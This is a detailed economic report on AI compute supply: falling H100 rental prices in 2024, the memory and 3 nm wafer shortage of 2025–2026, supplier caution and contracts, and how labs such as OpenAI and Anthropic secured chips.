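CoreWeave's gains lasted longer. The company, which once mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, increased its revenue from $15.8 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024 (The Block, *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*, 2025). Microsoft was its largest customer (CRN, *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*), and a single customer provided more than half of its 2024 revenue (Garfinkle, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*, 2025). Patel and Nishball estimate that Microsoft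 was spending about $200 million a month on neoclouds by October 2024, although it had its own teams building data centres. When Nvidia supplied chips to neoclouds, they also received some of the money Microsoft would have spent on its own servers.

Smaller companies struggled to get GPUs, as several of their founders told The New York Times in August 2023 (reprinted in Deccan Herald). Docugami, which analyses documents, considered moving GPUs from research to its product before a government programme gave it access to more. Hebbia, which makes office software, joined a four-month waiting list and ran small projects on a server in a closet. Eric Jonas, who was founding a drug discovery company, needed only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time and still could not find them. Each session would have cost him about $3,100 even at $8 per GPU-hour, so price was not the obstacle.

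These founders describe delays, but none says the shortage closed a business. Some found other suppliers. The venture capital firm Index Ventures arranged free chips from Oracle for its youngest companies. Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski founded the San Francisco Compute Group to rent out 512 H100s in small amounts; otherwise, Conrad said, "the incumbents all win."

The incumbents were also short of GPUs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shortage was delaying new features, including longer inputs and image handling, and Pascal quotes an anonymous source who said Microsoft was making its employees queue for GPUs. OpenAI lost some sales when a new feature was delayed, whereas a start-up without chips might have no product to sell.

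### How far rents fell

The popular account of 2024 has the H100 falling from $8 to $2 an hour. Those two prices come from different markets. Cheah's peak is what desperate founders paid for scarce chips, while his lowest prices come from auctions of small clusters for a few days or weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks two steadier measures in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an index that gives extra weight to the large clouds and a survey of one-year contracts:

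| Period | Cheah's market rates | SemiAnalysis index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | over $8 at the peak | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | about $2.85 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $1–2 at auction (August) | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |

The index fell by about 41% and one-year contract prices by about a third, while the popular account puts the fall at 75% or more. The contract prices matter most, since most GPU rentals by value are on contracts. They show that in 2023 a typical buyer with a one-year contract paid less than half of what a buyer without one paid at the peak. Start-ups seem to have had worse terms. Cheah reports that providers pressed them to reserve GPUs for three to five years at $4 or more an hour, with half or all of the money paid in advance.

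Rents fell in China as well. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024) reports a drop from RMB 120,000–180,000 a month to about RMB 75,000. It gives these figures per card, but RMB 75,000 a month is over $14 an hour, so they must be for servers of eight cards. On that reading, the rent per card fell from roughly $2.90–4.30 an hour to about $1.80.

High rents had attracted dozens of neoclouds to the business. Cheah estimates that an H100 costs about $50,000 to buy and install. Rented continuously at $4.70 an hour, it earns about $41,000 a year and pays for itself in about 15 months, ignoring electricity. At $2 an hour, that takes nearly three years. In December 2023, SemiAnalysis calculated that even a poorly run data centre borrowing at 13% interest could provide an H100 at a total cost of about $1.53 an hour. Rents had a long way to fall before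 owners would switch their chips off.

Meanwhile, TSMC was doubling its packaging capacity, and servers that had shipped six months late began to arrive. By February 2024, the wait for an H100 was down to three or four months, according to T0@st. Some companies cut their orders, and others had unused chips. Amazon began letting customers book H100s for short periods, which reduced the need to reserve them for years at a time (Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*).

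Buyers who had reserved chips in 2023 then added to the supply. By 2024, many had finished training their models or had decided to adapt an existing model instead. They had already paid for the chips, so any rental income was better than none, and they undercut the regular providers on resale markets. The San Francisco Compute Group, which had started out by sharing scarce chips, ran one of these markets.

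### Whether cheap chips let new developers in

The price fell partly because fewer companies wanted to build models. In 2024, Meta and others released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and some were about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Most start-ups and large businesses found it cheaper to fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own data, than to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning usually takes one server and seldom more than four, while training even a small model from scratch takes at least 16. Funding for new model developers fell sharply. Cheah estimates that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more H100 servers at once, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

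The low rents of 2024 are poor evidence that entry became easier, because rents can also fall when customers leave.

The discount was also smallest on what a new developer needed. Training a large model takes many servers joined by a fast network, and Cheah expected such clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90 an hour per GPU. A start-up that trained for 30 days on 3,500 H100s, the number Inflection used for a model comparable to GPT-3.5, would pay about $11.8 million at $4.70 an hour and $7.3 million at $2.90. The $4.5 million saving would help, but the largest developers were growing much faster than rents were falling. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Sitting on a Huge Stockpile of AI Chips* (Nolan, 2024) reports that Meta expected to own 340,000 H100s by the end of 2024, nearly 100 times as many as the start-up would rent.

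The largest developers gained little from the cheap chips either. Clusters of about 1,000 servers had become too small for them, so Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and OpenAI's partner Microsoft were building larger ones of their own. Their move away from the public clouds freed more H100s for others to rent. According to CNAS, the most common limit on their growth in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centres. In September 2024, when small clusters were renting cheaply, Huang still described customers who saw every chip as a gain for themselves and a loss for their rivals (Fortune (2024)).

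Cheah names no new developer that trained a large model on cheap rented chips. OpenAI's lead shrank in 2024, but the open-weight models that narrowed it included Llama 3 from Meta, one of the largest buyers of H100s. Llama 3 also came out before rents reached their lowest point. Cheap chips helped companies that adapt and run other people's models. Cheah's company, Featherless.AI, is one of them, so he has an interest in low rents, but that gives him no obvious reason to play down the number of new developers.

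Some newcomers got large clusters cheaply from investors. Patel and Nishball describe venture capital firms and similar funds, such as Andromeda, that offered their portfolio companies short-term use of 512 or about 1,000 GPUs at well below market rates in exchange for shares. A start-up needed an investor's approval to use one of these clusters.

### Over-ordering and the next generation of chips

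Much of this fits the rationing game, in which buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need. One cloud executive told Pascal in 2023 that scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them and made them scarcer. Pascal's estimate of demand, 432,000 H100s, counts some chips twice, once for the cloud that buys them and again for the start-up that rents them. In July 2023, Wei expected packaging to stay tight until towards the end of 2024, but waiting times fell months earlier, which suggests some orders did not reflect real needs.

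Nvidia's way of rationing chips gave buyers another reason to order too many. Allocating chips by past purchases discourages over-ordering when those purchases were made before the shortage. But buyers of H100s in 2024 expected those purchases to count towards their place in the queue for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to an analyst in Fierce Network's *Nvidia's Hopper is hot*.

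The surplus of 2022 had hurt chipmakers because their customers could cancel orders. The start-ups of 2023 had paid in advance, so their surplus reached the rental market, and the losses fell on them, their investors and the neoclouds that bought H100s late. Nvidia avoided these losses. Its combined sales of the H100 and the similar H200 peaked at 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024, just as auction rents fell to $1 to $2 an hour, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the think tank IFP.

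Sales of the two chips then fell to 23,000 by the last quarter of 2025 because customers had moved to Blackwell, which did the same work at a lower cost, and not because of over-ordering. A better chip also lowers rents for older ones, and it can do so before it arrives, because anyone signing a three-year lease in 2024 knew that the H100 would soon be out of date.

It is hard to say how much of the 2024 fall was due to Blackwell. Rents fell fastest before it was widely available. After that, one-year H100 contracts fell only from about $2.00 at the end of 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, although most of the industry had expected a steep drop, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In 2026, when chips were scarce again, the same contracts cost more than at the end of 2024.

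## The memory and wafer shortage of 2025–2026

Rents for old chips rose in 2026 because factories could not make enough new ones. The bottleneck in 2023 had been packaging, which TSMC largely relieved within two years by adding packaging lines. In 2025 and 2026, advanced wafers and memory ran short, and greatly increasing production of either requires new factories. In 2023 and 2024, while start-ups were waiting for H100s, the companies that could have built those factories were cutting investment.

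### Low investment, then a jump in demand

TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS. Memory makers were losing money, and AI was still a small part of TSMC's business. The totals that TSMC gave on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) allow a year-by-year comparison:

| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
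|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | $66 billion, an average of $33 billion a year |
| 2023 | $30.3 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from subtraction, since TSMC gave $167 billion for five years and $101 billion for the last three.

Demand for AI chips then grew faster than TSMC had forecast. During 2025 it expected its revenue from accelerators to grow by about 45% a year until 2029. By October it thought growth would be a little faster, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call, and in January 2026 it raised the forecast to between 55% and 60%. Over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies sales by 6.4 and growth of 57% multiplies them by 9.5, so TSMC had in effect raised its forecast for 2029 by about half. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd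 Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei would not give a new figure because the forecast kept rising.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast for total sales growth in 2026 from almost 30% in January to 44% in October. It raised its capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there. TSMC may struggle to spend that much. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching even the bottom of the range requires $19.4 billion in the last quarter, nearly 25% more than its highest quarterly spending so far. In July it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it described equipment as in tight supply, according to the transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*.

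### How 3 nm wafers sold out

TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more by the end of the year, according to CNAS. Until then, they had mostly made processors for phones and PCs. Nvidia, Google and Amazon then moved their accelerators to 3 nm at about the same time, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell used a 4 nm process, while its successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for the company's advanced processes at about three times its capacity. Phantom orders may have inflated that ratio, but they cannot explain why the lines were full.

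Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers are the obvious source of extra wafers. If they gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided that Nvidia could get the memory and packaging for them. TSMC's revenue has already shifted in this direction. The share from smartphones fell from 32% in the last quarter of 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, while the share from the category that includes AI chips grew from 55% to 68%.

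TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it has reached the planned level, but it made an exception for 3 nm. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it announced new 3 nm production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. It is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production.

Packaging also remains a problem. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, and noted that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. In July, however, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival technology as a way to meet some of the demand.

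### Why accelerators take so much memory from phones

Memory became scarce in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026). Cloud companies were buying both HBM for accelerators and large amounts of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM that servers use. The three big memory makers gave their best production lines to these two products, which left less capacity for phones and PCs.

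HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate the ratio at about three to one, rising to nearly four to one with HBM4, which entered production in 2026. At three to one, the wafers used for a hypothetical accelerator with 300 GB of HBM could have made 900 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 75 phones with 12 GB each. At four to one, they could have made 1,200 GB, enough for 100 phones. A million such accelerators would therefore use wafers that could have supplied the memory for 75 to 100 million phones.

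The amount of HBM in each accelerator is rising too. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin. TrendForce estimated that total HBM demand grew by more than 130% in 2025 and would grow by more than 70% in 2026.

The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the gigabytes that buyers want in 2026. It takes about 22% of the wafers, because a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The same ratio limits how much a slump in phones and PCs can add to HBM supply. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the freed gigabytes are ordinary DRAM. If makers switched those lines to HBM, they would get only a third as many gigabytes,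 or about 27% of the year's demand. The analysis's base case is a fall of 10% to 15%.

Makers have also lost much of their reason to switch lines to HBM. A gigabyte of HBM3e, the previous generation, used to cost four to five times as much as a gigabyte of server DDR5. TrendForce expected the multiple to shrink to between one and two by the end of 2026. Because HBM uses three to four times the wafer, it has to sell for three to four times the price just to bring in the same revenue per wafer:

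| Price of HBM, as a multiple of DDR5 | Revenue per HBM wafer at 3 : 1, for each $1 from a DDR5 wafer | The same at 4 : 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | $1.50 | $1.13 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| 2 | $0.67 | $0.50 |

The table leaves out the extra cost of stacking HBM, which would make the comparison worse for HBM. The multiple fell because ordinary DRAM prices rose while contracts held HBM prices steady. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) collects analysts' forecasts for 2026, in which ordinary DRAM prices rise by between 54% (Micron) and 116% (Samsung), and HBM prices by between 1% (SK hynix) and 22% (Micron).

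Chip designers who want more HBM in 2027 will therefore have to pay more for it. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the hypothetical accelerator's 300 GB (2,400 gigabits) of memory would cost $7,200 to $13,200.

### How far memory prices rose

According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% during 2025, and the price of NAND flash, which stores data long term, rose by over 300%. In January 2026, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise by more than 70% that year. Contract prices then rose by about 80% in the second quarter alone.

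东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives the rises for the second and third quarters, and an estimate of 20% for the fourth that TrendForce relayed from press reports. TrendForce's own forecast for the fourth quarter was 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The forecasts for 2027 come from EconoTimes. The series do not cover exactly the same products, so the index in the last column is approximate:

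| Quarter | Change in DRAM price | Index (first quarter of 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | 180 |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | 252 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10% to +20% | 277–302 |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5% to +10% | 291–333 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3% to +8% | 300–359 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0% to +5% | 300–377 |
| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0% to +5% | 300–396 |

On these figures, prices roughly tripled between the first and last quarters of 2026. Buyers will pay more in 2027 even if prices stop rising in the spring, because the 2027 average would still be about 50% higher than the 2026 average.

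High prices have had a weak effect on demand. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that most phones and PCs already have about the minimum memory that users accept, and that an AI server with less memory does less work. But demand has fallen at the cheap end of the market. Between late 2025 and mid-January 2026, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2026 phone production from slight growth to a 7% fall, and expected cheap phones to go back to 4 GB of memory. Analysts cited by CNAS in May expected the phone market to shrink by 13% and the PC market by 11%.

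Cloud companies kept buying memory even as it took up a growing share of their budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that their capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, they would spend 198 in 2026, including 105 on everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend 297, but only 95 of it on everything except memory. Their total spending would therefore grow by half in 2027 but buy fewer processors, buildings and power supplies, unless those became cheaper.

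That forecast is already partly out of date because TrendForce lowered its memory revenue estimates in November. It still expects DRAM makers to take in $1.15 trillion in 2027, 69% more than in 2026.

TSMC has rationed wafers mostly by deciding how many each customer gets, and has raised its prices much less than memory makers have. Wei said in July that customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly raised its prices four- or fivefold, and joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's own margin rose from 62.3% at the end of 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. A rich company can therefore outbid others for memory much more easily than for 3 nm wafers.

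### Why suppliers stayed cautious

Wei told investors in January that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether AI was earning them money, and had checked their finances. TSMC now also checks its customers' data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. In October it said it had sent its own staff to inspect construction sites and power supplies in the United States.

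These checks cannot settle how much to build, because each customer's forecast can be honest and the total still too high. Wei believes that his customers give him their true forecasts, but he said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth". If four cloud companies each sincerely expect to win 40% of a market, their forecasts add up to 160% of it, and a chipmaker that built for all four would have too much capacity even though none of them had placed a phantom order.

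Memory makers are even more cautious, because overbuilding bankrupted many of their former competitors. In each boom, companies built new factories in response to high prices, and the factories often opened after demand had fallen.

Some analysts see this caution as a strategy. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes supply as managed, with makers letting prices reflect scarcity instead of filling every production line. Bateman, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, goes further and accuses the memory makers of engineering the shortage. The low investment of 2023 and 2024 fits either account, because a cautious firm and a firm that profits from scarcity would both build slowly. But makers cut that investment while they were losing money, before anyone could foresee the boom of 2025. TrendForce also expects NAND output to rise enough in 2027 to cause a surplus,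 which is evidence against a deliberate shortage.

TSMC has another reason to build: a long shortage helps its competitors. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla has placed some of its AI chips with Samsung as well as TSMC, and that Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's packaging. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but Wei would not commit to a schedule, which will depend on the market.

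### How contracts shift the risk

A supplier that fears idle factories can ask its customers to share the cost of them. In an invented example, a memory maker can build a production line for $10 billion. The output will be worth $16 billion if AI demand holds up and $4 billion if it collapses, and the maker thinks the two equally likely. On average it would break even, and it might lose $6 billion, so it does not build. Now a group of cloud companies signs a contract to buy half of the output for $5 billion, whatever happens to the market:

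| | Demand holds | Demand collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's result without a contract | +$6 billion | −$6 billion |
| Maker's result with the contract | +$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Cloud companies' result on the contract | +$3 billion | −$3 billion |

The contract halves the maker's potential loss. The cloud companies take on the other half in return for cheap memory if the boom continues. In the newsvendor rule, this lowers the maker's cost of idle capacity, and a maker that worries mainly about ruin will build the line.

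A promise to buy protects the maker only if the buyer keeps it, and a buyer in a slump will try to renegotiate. A prepayment is safer because the maker already has the money. The start-ups that prepaid for H100s in 2023, rather than Nvidia, bore the losses when rental prices fell in 2024.

Memory contracts often let the price move within a band. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that in the fourth quarter of 2026 these bands kept some sellers' prices for server memory rising more slowly than the market. Those sellers gave up part of the gains from the boom, but whether the bands will protect them in a slump is unknown, because there hasn't been one. Some cloud companies cut their orders for server memory from the fourth quarter, but others quickly took up the supply, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

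The protection may also be weakest when makers need it most, because a collapse in AI demand would leave factories idle and at the same time hurt the cloud companies and AI labs that sign the largest contracts.

Buyers without contracts are worse off. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the long-term agreements to worsen the imbalance between supply and demand in 2027. In October, industry sources told Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that leading makers' DRAM supply would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expects total DRAM output to rise in 2027. Both forecasts can be right if the cuts fall on customers outside the agreements, such as firms that assemble memory modules for PCs. PC makers with agreements for 2026 are receiving the promised amounts, but 蘇 reports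 that their supply may shrink in 2027 as memory makers move capacity to servers.

### Helium, earthquakes and trade measures

In March 2026, missile and drone strikes hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, a centre of the country's natural gas industry. Chipmakers use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool wafers and detect leaks, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. The strikes stopped production, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports.

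The price of helium doubled. Bateman wrote that factories in Taiwan and South Korea were rationing it and that chip output might fall. In April, CTech's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem* stated that production cuts had begun, without naming a factory or giving the size of the cuts. It also predicted wider effects in late 2026.

TSMC's results show no such loss. In April the company said it had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term disruption. Its factories were slightly busier in the second quarter than in the first, and its sales grew by 12% in that quarter and 16% in the next, above its own forecast. Its gross margin rose from 66.2% to 67.7% in the second quarter, although it had warned that higher gas prices might reduce its profits.

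The evidence about South Korean memory makers, which depended more on Qatar, is less direct. DRAM prices rose by about 80% in the quarter after the strikes, which is consistent with lost factory output. But prices were already rising steeply before March, and in October TrendForce attributed the shortfall in server memory to component shortages, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible production lines. The helium interruption raised chipmakers' costs and led them to stockpile, but nobody has published an estimate of any lost chip output.

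TSMC estimated its losses from the January 2025 earthquake near Tainan at about NT$5.3 billion, roughly 0.6% of its sales that quarter. That is small compared with the gap between supply and demand, but a stronger earthquake could do far more harm because the industry makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan.

Prices of tungsten, gallium and germanium rose steeply after China restricted their export, according to CTech, which gives no figure for lost chip production. American export rules have also changed which chips TSMC makes. CNAS reports that when uncertainty over licences held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Rubin, so the wafers still went into accelerators.

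### When suppliers expect relief

Predictions of when supply will catch up have slipped repeatedly:

| Date | Who | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TSMC | Work to narrow the gap in wafers would run into 2026 |
| December 2025 | Micron | Memory will stay well short of demand "for the foreseeable future" |
| January 2026 | TSMC | Narrowing the gap will take hard work in both 2026 and 2027 |
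| April 2026 | TSMC | Wafers will remain very tight |
| By May 2026 | SK hynix | The memory shortage could last until 2030 |
| June 2026 | IDC | The memory shortage will last beyond 2027 in important products |
| July 2026 | TSMC | Demand will be strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip |
| October 2026 | TSMC | No way to tell whether the gap in wafers will widen or narrow |

At the start of 2026, many in the industry expected a pause, according to IDC, because new factories were opening and phones were selling badly. In April, Wei said that new factories take two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. He gave no date for when supply would meet demand, but CNAS took his remarks to mean 2027. By October, Wei could not say whether the gap was growing or shrinking, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was building new factories, 郑 (2026)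 reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

The expected end of the shortage moved later because demand grew, even though new supply was due to arrive sooner than planned. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona factory from 2028 to the third quarter of 2027, and in October it added another 3 nm factory in Tainan, planned for the first half of 2028. Intel was an exception, delaying its Ohio factories from 2026 to 2030.

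The first signs of easing appeared in November 2026. TrendForce expects DRAM to stay in short supply throughout 2027 but thinks prices may stop rising in the second half of the year. The research firm Counterpoint expects them to stabilize around mid-2027. Even then, DRAM would cost about three times as much as in early 2026, so buyers would get only limited relief. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to ease sooner, staying flat or falling by as much as 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

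DRAM could follow later. TechInsights estimates that a memory factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, so most factories begun in 2026 will reach that point between 2029 and 2031. Whether they open during a shortage or a glut depends on AI demand in those years, which no supplier can forecast well.

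## How the 2026 shortage divided compute among AI labs

By early 2026, even the richest labs could not get all the chips they wanted. CNAS observes that a lab's tightest constraint depends on the contracts and equipment it already has. Labs that had ordered heavily in 2025 could keep growing, while those that had ordered cautiously had to limit customers' use or pay extra for the remaining capacity.

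### Where each lab gets its chips

The five labs with the most compute entered the shortage in different positions. Epoch AI estimates how much each used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, with Google and Meta counted only for their frontier AI divisions:

| Lab | Compute in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Long rental contracts with cloud companies |
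| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon's and Google's chips and Nvidia GPUs, all rented |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its own data centres, plus new cloud contracts |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres in Memphis |

The intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI, and xAI probably had the least.

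Google designs its own chips, so it does not depend on Nvidia's allocations, but it still needs TSMC to make them. According to CNAS, Google reportedly could not meet its chip production targets for 2026 because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of its output from four million chips to three million. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company "supply constrained". DeepMind also has to share Google's AI compute with the company's cloud business, which gets about half of it and whose customers include Anthropic.

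Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. It has since signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it cannot buy new servers fast enough.

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had the least compute and became a landlord. In May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what the two sites contained at the end of 2025. xAI is still expanding Colossus 2 for its own use, but Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well.

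OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic started from a lower base, but its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending went from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's plan for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter.

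### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic published its share-sale prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. The prospectus names the company's compute suppliers and the sums attached to each for the first time, according to Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. The three cloud commitments below come from the amended version, as reported by Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceX figure comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and the Broadcom figure from Parekh.

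| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google TPU systems) | about $161 billion | Five-year leases |
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |

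Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different obligations. Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which uses the amended prospectus, gives $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases that have not started. Half of that sum falls due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045. Some of the electricity contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

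Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so they bear the risk of delay, while Anthropic bears the risk that demand falls. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic owed $69.8 billion over the next 12 months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at that rate. Rents began falling in November 2026, so some of Anthropic's compute contracts may already cost more than the market price.

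Several of Anthropic's compute suppliers are also its rivals, investors and customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

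Anthropic has two ways to limit this dependence. Over several years it wrote software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, so it can buy whichever are available. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases data centres from companies that don't compete with it in AI models. The first leases run for five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest.

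### What a lab does when it runs short

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had chosen to buy less compute than he could have. Labs must usually pay for compute before they know how many customers they will have, and Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). He would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankruptcy. In December 2025 he had accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, according to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

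Demand for Claude grew faster than Anthropic had planned. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude's usage limits at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reports that by mid-April some heavy users were running out after a few prompts and planning their workdays around when their limits reset. That month OpenAI also wrote to its investors, presenting its compute as an advantage over Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026).

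The limits lasted about two months. After the Colossus deal in May, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits in its coding tool, Claude Code, and stopped cutting individual subscribers' use at peak hours, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*. Few customers seem to have left. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in May. Revenue might have grown faster with more chips, but OpenAI did not take most of Anthropic's business.

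The main cost of Anthropic's caution was the higher price it paid for compute it secured late. Epoch AI puts the Colossus deal at up to $15 billion a year, which would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent if Anthropic were renting only Colossus 1. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, which lowers the hourly figure by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

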